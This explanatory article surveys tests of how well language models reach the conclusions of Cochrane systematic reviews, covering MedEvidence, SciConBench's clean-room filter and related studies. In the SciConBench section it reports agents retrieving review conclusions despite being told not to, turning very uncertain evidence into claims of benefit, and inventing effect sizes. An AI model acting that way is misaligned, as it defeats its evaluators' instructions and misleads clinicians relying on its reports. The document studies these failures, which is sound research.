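For example, reviewers for Cochrane, a non-profit organisation whose volunteers write systematic reviews, combined the two-year results of two trials of the cholera vaccine Shanchol, one in India and one in Bangladesh. In India, vaccinated people had 0.24 times the cholera risk of unvaccinated people (95% interval 0.19 to 0.30). In Bangladesh, the ratio was 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74). Vaccinated people had a lower risk in both trials, but the intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the ratios.

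Each trial counts towards the average in proportion to its weight:

weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of the trial's result (here the logarithm of the ratio), which is smaller for more precise trials. τ² estimates how much the true effect varies from trial to trial. If the reviewers had assumed that the vaccine works equally well everywhere, τ² would have been zero and the combined ratio 0.32, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.38. They allowed the effect to vary and got 0.36, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.81. The second interval is much wider because the trials' results differ.

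Reviewers then rate the certainty of the evidence, meaning how far they trust the result. Cochrane uses GRADE, a system with four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating for flaws in the trials, conflicting results, wide confidence intervals, patients or outcomes that don't quite fit the question, and signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. The Shanchol reviewers rated the two-year result moderate, but the one-year and five-year results high.

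Reviewers' certainty about a finding is separate from the size of the effect. They can have little trust in a large effect from poor trials, and can be highly certain that a treatment makes no difference when the trials are large and sound.

### A test that supplies the studies

In 2025, *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* introduced MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question compares an outcome under one treatment with the same outcome under another. The model receives the studies that the reviewers used, some in full and the rest as abstracts, and chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers had results but could not draw a conclusion from them. "Insufficient data" means that the studies had too little data on the outcome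 to analyse.

The researchers tested 24 models. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62% correct (interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 scored 60%. There were 53 questions that no model answered correctly. Models trained to reason did not consistently do better, medical training did not help, and size made little difference above about 70 billion parameters. Newer models have replaced all 24, and there don't seem to be any published MedEvidence scores for them. The existing scores are therefore out of date, but the kinds of mistake are still worth knowing.

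Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". They also did worse on questions where reviewers had rated the certainty of the evidence lower. These findings partly overlap, because reviewers mostly call an effect uncertain when the evidence is poor.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source agreed with the review's answer, and 41% of the time when none did. The researchers take this as a sign that models can't evaluate evidence critically. But DeepSeek V3 also labelled the sources, and a source counted as agreeing if the model gave the review's answer when shown only that source. The comparison therefore partly measures the model's consistency with itself, especially on questions with a single source, where the labelling and the test were nearly the same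 task. When a question had several sources and none agreed, a right answer is a small success, because the model must have learned something from the combination that it had not learned from any one study.

The researchers also tried a prompt that made models note each study's design, population and level of evidence before answering. It did not consistently help, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. A similar instruction had worked in the spin experiment, where models rated treatments more cautiously after looking for spin. With the new prompt, the model had to summarise each study and then answer from its own summaries, so it may have lost details it needed.

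### Mistakes by the models and by the answer key

The researchers print several of DeepSeek V3's answers with the evidence behind them. Four of them show how hard the label "uncertain" is to apply:

| Question | Evidence | Reviewers' answer | DeepSeek V3's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does methylphenidate reduce fatigue more than a placebo? | One trial in Parkinson's disease; fatigue fell significantly with the drug and non-significantly with the placebo | No difference | Lower |
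| Does daily testing of pupils and staff exposed to COVID-19 lead to more infections than ten days of isolation? | One trial; ratio of 0.96 for infections with symptoms (interval 0.75 to 1.22); many staff test results missing | Uncertain effect | No difference |
| Does closing a hole in the heart prevent strokes better than drugs do? | Three trials; p = 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08 in the main analyses | No difference | Uncertain effect |
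| Does routinely measuring the stomach contents of newborns affect a serious bowel disease? | One trial of 87 infants; two cases with routine measurement and none without | Uncertain effect | Uncertain effect |

DeepSeek V3's answer about methylphenidate is a clear error. The model repeated the trial's own analysis, which compared each group with its own starting point, but the question is whether the drug did better than the placebo. A significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other do not show that it did, because the two falls may be almost the same size. The reviewers compared the groups directly and found no significant difference.

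The reviewers distrusted the COVID-19 trial's result because of the missing tests and the wide interval. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper but mentioned neither problem. It also used the result for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

The model's answer about strokes is easier to defend, because three non-significant results, one of them at p = 0.08, are weak evidence that two treatments are equally good. However, the people who wrote the answer key recorded "no difference" whenever reviewers reported "no significant difference". Some answers in the key therefore contain the mistake that a careful model should avoid, and this rule must cause some of the confusion between "uncertain effect" and "no difference".

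The answer key also simplifies certainty by using "lower" both when reviewers wrote that a treatment reduces something and when they wrote only that it may. The researchers left out conclusions in which reviewers reported a difference but were very uncertain about it. MedEvidence can therefore test whether a model recognises evidence too weak for any conclusion, but not whether it distinguishes the finer degrees of certainty found in most reviews.

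Strict marking also lowered some models' scores. When asked whether an antiseptic for the umbilical cord reduces deaths among newborns, DeepSeek V3 correctly answered "lower", but the scoring program marked it wrong because the word was in bold. Several weaker models lost many more points by not answering in the required form. On average, only 58% of the answers in the right form were correct, so formatting explains only part of the low scores.

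Only two models correctly answered whether antibiotics before breast cancer surgery prevent wound infections. Some of the seven studies had found a significant benefit and others had not, but the reviewers concluded from all seven that antibiotics reduce infections. DeepSeek V3, one of the two models that were right, reached its answer by listing the studies for and against. It did not try to combine the numbers in this or the other printed examples with conflicting studies.

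### A test that requires searching

A reviewer normally has to find the studies as well. Jung and colleagues test this with SciConBench (released June 2026, revised November), a set of about 9,200 questions from Cochrane reviews. An AI agent receives a question, searches the web and writes a conclusion of up to a paragraph. A model judge then checks the conclusion fact by fact against the review. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

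For the main comparison, Jung and colleagues used 268 reviews published after the proprietary models' training data ended. This prevents a model from recalling a review from training, but not from finding it online. They told agents not to use Cochrane reviews, but agents retrieved the reviews' conclusions anyway.

They therefore built what they call a clean room. A filter on the agents' search and browsing tools uses the review's title and publication date to remove pages that would give the answer away, but leaves the original studies available. For most agents, the filter affected between half and four-fifths of Google searches, so the answer was evidently very easy to find without the filter.

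The table gives the F1 scores with no web access, with the open web and in the clean room. Deep Research agents, which search and read many pages before they write, can't run without the web.

| System | No web access | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research | Not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
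| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Every system did worse in the clean room, and those that had gained most from the open web lost most of that gain. Jung and colleagues infer that much of the earlier performance came from looking up the answer. The first and last columns support this inference. With the review hidden, models that could search for the original studies scored about the same as when they answered from memory, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower.

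This may be because the models are bad at using the studies they find. Alternatively, they may already know the main trials, so finding them again adds little. A review from 2025 can rest largely on research from years before. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but the agents' records, described below, give some support to the first.

Newer models have made some progress. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven recent models in the clean room on 185 reviews published since July 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, while the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The 0.337 scored by o3 Deep Research comes from an earlier set of reviews, so it is not strictly comparable with GPT-6.1 Sol's score. But Kimi K3 scored 0.308 on 100 of the earlier reviews and 0.323 on the later ones, so the two sets are probably about equally hard. Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over o3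 Deep Research is therefore likely to be real.

### How low these scores are

The review authors' own conclusions score about 0.95 by the same method. That isn't a human baseline, because a second team of experts with the same studies would choose and word its points differently. Nobody knows what that team would score, so it is hard to say how far 0.411 is from expert work.

Some of the gap comes from length. The reviews' own conclusions contain about ten facts each on average, while GPT-5.1's contain more than 50. The instructions encourage this by requiring a "comprehensive" paragraph on the strengths and limits of the evidence and the research still needed. A fact missing from the review counts as unsupported even if it is true and comes from a good trial. In the clean room, 49% of o3 Deep Research's facts were unsupported in this sense, and only 6% contradicted the review.

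By a rough calculation, the agent's precision would rise from 0.44 to about 0.9 if all of those unsupported facts were true and the judge accepted them. Its F1 would still be only about 0.5, because it covered a third of the facts in the authors' conclusions. Some of the missing facts may be minor, but a doctor would want to know others, such as those about side effects or quality of life.

Contradictions are more worrying than omissions or additions. Depending on the setting, 45% to 84% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. GPT-5.1 had the highest share, but its long conclusions also gave it the most chances to make a mistake. About 4% of its facts were contradictions, or roughly two per conclusion. A better comparison is between o3 Deep Research's conclusions when the review was available and when it was hidden. Hiding the review raised the share with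 a contradiction from 55% to 73%, even though the conclusions contained slightly fewer facts.

Hiding the review is a fair way to test whether an agent can draw a conclusion from studies, but a doctor using the agent would want it to find the review. Jung and colleagues therefore also tested three consumer products on the open web. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, did best with an F1 of 0.522, and Google's AI Overview scored 0.384. About half of OpenEvidence's conclusions still contradicted the review on at least one point. These products could look up the review, so their mistakes can't all come from the difficulty of combining studies.

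### What goes wrong

Jung and colleagues read 30 of the conclusions to classify their errors, one of which was getting the direction of an effect wrong. For example, on strokes caused by bleeding in the brain, o3 Deep Research wrote that large trials had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery after early open surgery. The Cochrane reviewers had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. This is only partly a reversal, because the agent described one kind of surgery and the reviewers' statement is broader. But it would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether surgery helps.

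Another kind of error was misdescribing the quality of the evidence. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, reduced cardiovascular risk factors and disease more than usual diets. The reviewers rated the certainty low to very low and called the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive. There can be good evidence that a diet lowers blood pressure but little evidence that it prevents heart attacks, and the model described the evidence for both risk factors and disease as high-quality.

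Conclusions could also be too general. When asked about programmes for young children with obesity, Perplexity's model Sonar Reasoning Pro wrote that they "consistently improve" activity, diet and knowledge. The reviewers stated that such programmes may slightly improve quality of life, which the quoted part of the model's answer does not mention.

To find out where such errors arise, Jung and colleagues examined 20 randomly chosen logs of what agents searched for, read and wrote. In 18 logs, the agent made mistakes when turning what it had found into a conclusion (synthesis). Agents changed "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, sometimes after they had retrieved the Cochrane review itself. They also gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Six logs showed problems with finding or choosing studies, so at least four had both kinds of problem.

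The true share of logs with synthesis errors is clearly large, but with only 20 logs it could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The comparison with retrieval errors is less certain, because an invented number is easy to spot in a log but a trial the agent never found doesn't appear there. Jung and colleagues note that even the stronger models did not cover all the evidence.

### Rating the certainty of evidence

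Two other studies asked models to rate the strength of evidence directly. The models did poorly, but neither study showed them the evidence.

In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 answered from memory questions based on 8,533 Cochrane abstracts. It chose correctly between "yes", "no" and "no evidence" 68% of the time, while answering "yes" every time would have scored about 61%. It did worst on questions where the answer was "no evidence". It rated the quality of the evidence correctly, on a five-level scale, in only 39% of cases. Its accuracy rose from 59% for reviews with few citations to 79% for those with the most, as one would expect if it was recalling findings that appeared often in its training data.

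The researchers then retested the model on questions it had got wrong, this time giving it abstracts to read. It got 79% right with the abstract of the relevant review, which states the answer, and 23% with up to three related abstracts from PubMed. This shows that the questions are much easier when the conclusion is already written down. It isn't a clean measure of synthesis, though, because the related abstracts may not have contained enough to settle the question.

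*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* asked 22 open models to grade short clinical claims as having high, moderate, low or very low support. Their grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical method predicted the correct grades moderately well from the models' internal activity, but it relied mostly on the wording of the claims and did not carry over to new topics.

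The labels in that study make the failure less surprising. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, which the researcher ranked against one another by an automatic score for risk of bias. A model that reads one sentence about a trial's findings has little chance of guessing where the trial falls in that ranking. To test whether models can rate certainty as reviewers do, researchers would have to give them all the trials behind a result, then compare the models' GRADE ratings and reasons for downgrading with those of experts.

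### Comparison with single abstracts

It is tempting to conclude that models can write a conclusion from one abstract but not from many studies. Li and colleagues' conclusion task, MedEvidence and SciConBench differ in too many ways to support that:

| Test | What the model receives | What it produces | What can lower its score apart from a bad inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' task | One abstract without its conclusion | A short conclusion | Choosing a different main finding, or adding figures |
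| MedEvidence | The studies behind one result in a review | One of five answers | The wrong format, or a flaw in the answer key |
| SciConBench | A question and access to the web | A paragraph | Missing a study, or adding true facts that the review leaves out |

MedEvidence is the better test of drawing conclusions, because every model is given the evidence. Some of its questions rest on a single study, so unlike the others, it also allows a comparison between one study and many. No model reached 60% on the single-study questions, and accuracy showed no clear trend as the number of studies increased. Accuracy did fall as the total length of the text increased, at least in models below 100 billion parameters. The reviews had at most 12 studies each, so the result may not hold for a review with 50.

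Even the single-study questions in MedEvidence are hard, because the answers come from reviewers rather than the study's authors. In Li and colleagues' task, a model that repeats the authors' interpretation of their results will usually match the reference conclusion. In MedEvidence, doing so fails whenever the reviewers disagreed with the authors, as they did about methylphenidate. The same model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. The number of studies matters less here than whether the model has to check a study's claims or can just repeat them.

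SciConBench is closer to what people actually ask these systems to do, but its scores are weaker evidence about any single ability. An agent can lose points by missing a trial, misjudging one, or choosing different facts from those the authors chose. The contradictions and logs are better evidence about synthesis than the F1 scores.

### Where models match reviewers

Much of a systematic review is more routine work. Reviewers sift thousands of papers for the relevant ones, copy results into tables and check each study for flaws. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a system called otto-SR selected papers and extracted data better than graduate-level researchers. It kept 96.7% of the papers that belonged in a review, while the researchers kept 81.7%, and both correctly rejected about 98% of the rest. It extracted 93.1% of the data correctly, against 79.7% for the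 researchers. Its judgements of the risk of bias in randomised trials scored 0.98 for agreement with the reference answers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The system then repeated and updated the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews included 64, though some of the extra studies may have been too recent for those reviews. After two people checked the discrepancies, the results of two reviews became statistically significant and the result of one stopped being significant. Missing studies can therefore change a review's conclusion, and a system that finds them can improve that conclusion even if a person writes it. The study did not test whether the system could write a conclusion.

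Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard, because they often disagree with each other. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) describes a review in which pairs of people extracted data from 536 papers over about a year and agreed on 74% of the entries on average. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), models, reviewers and the papers' own authors checked whether 17 observational studies reported everything on a standard list, and agreed 85% of the time. Agreement varied more on the items about methods. Checking whether a paper reports its methods is easier than judging whether the methods were good.

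Results for data extraction are mixed. Tan and D'Souza, in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, asked two models to extract complete records from studies in five fields, each linking the right variables, statistical method and effect size. The models did moderately well on single items but almost never got a full record right, and they did worse when given many papers at once. They swapped causes with outcomes and attached numbers to the wrong analysis.

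This conflicts with the otto-SR results less than it appears to. Tan and D'Souza chose studies that report associations between variables, and a single paper may report dozens of these in similar form. The otto-SR researchers built a workflow for the job and tested it on published reviews, which specify what to extract. This suggests that a model does better when someone has already decided which number to extract.

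A model also doesn't have to do the statistics. *AutoForest* (2026) describes a system in which models extract the results from each study, people can check them, and a standard statistical package calculates the combined effect and measures how much the studies' results differ. For the two Shanchol trials, such a package would return the ratio of 0.36 and its wide interval every time. Somebody would still have to rate the evidence as moderate rather than high because the results from India and Bangladesh differ.
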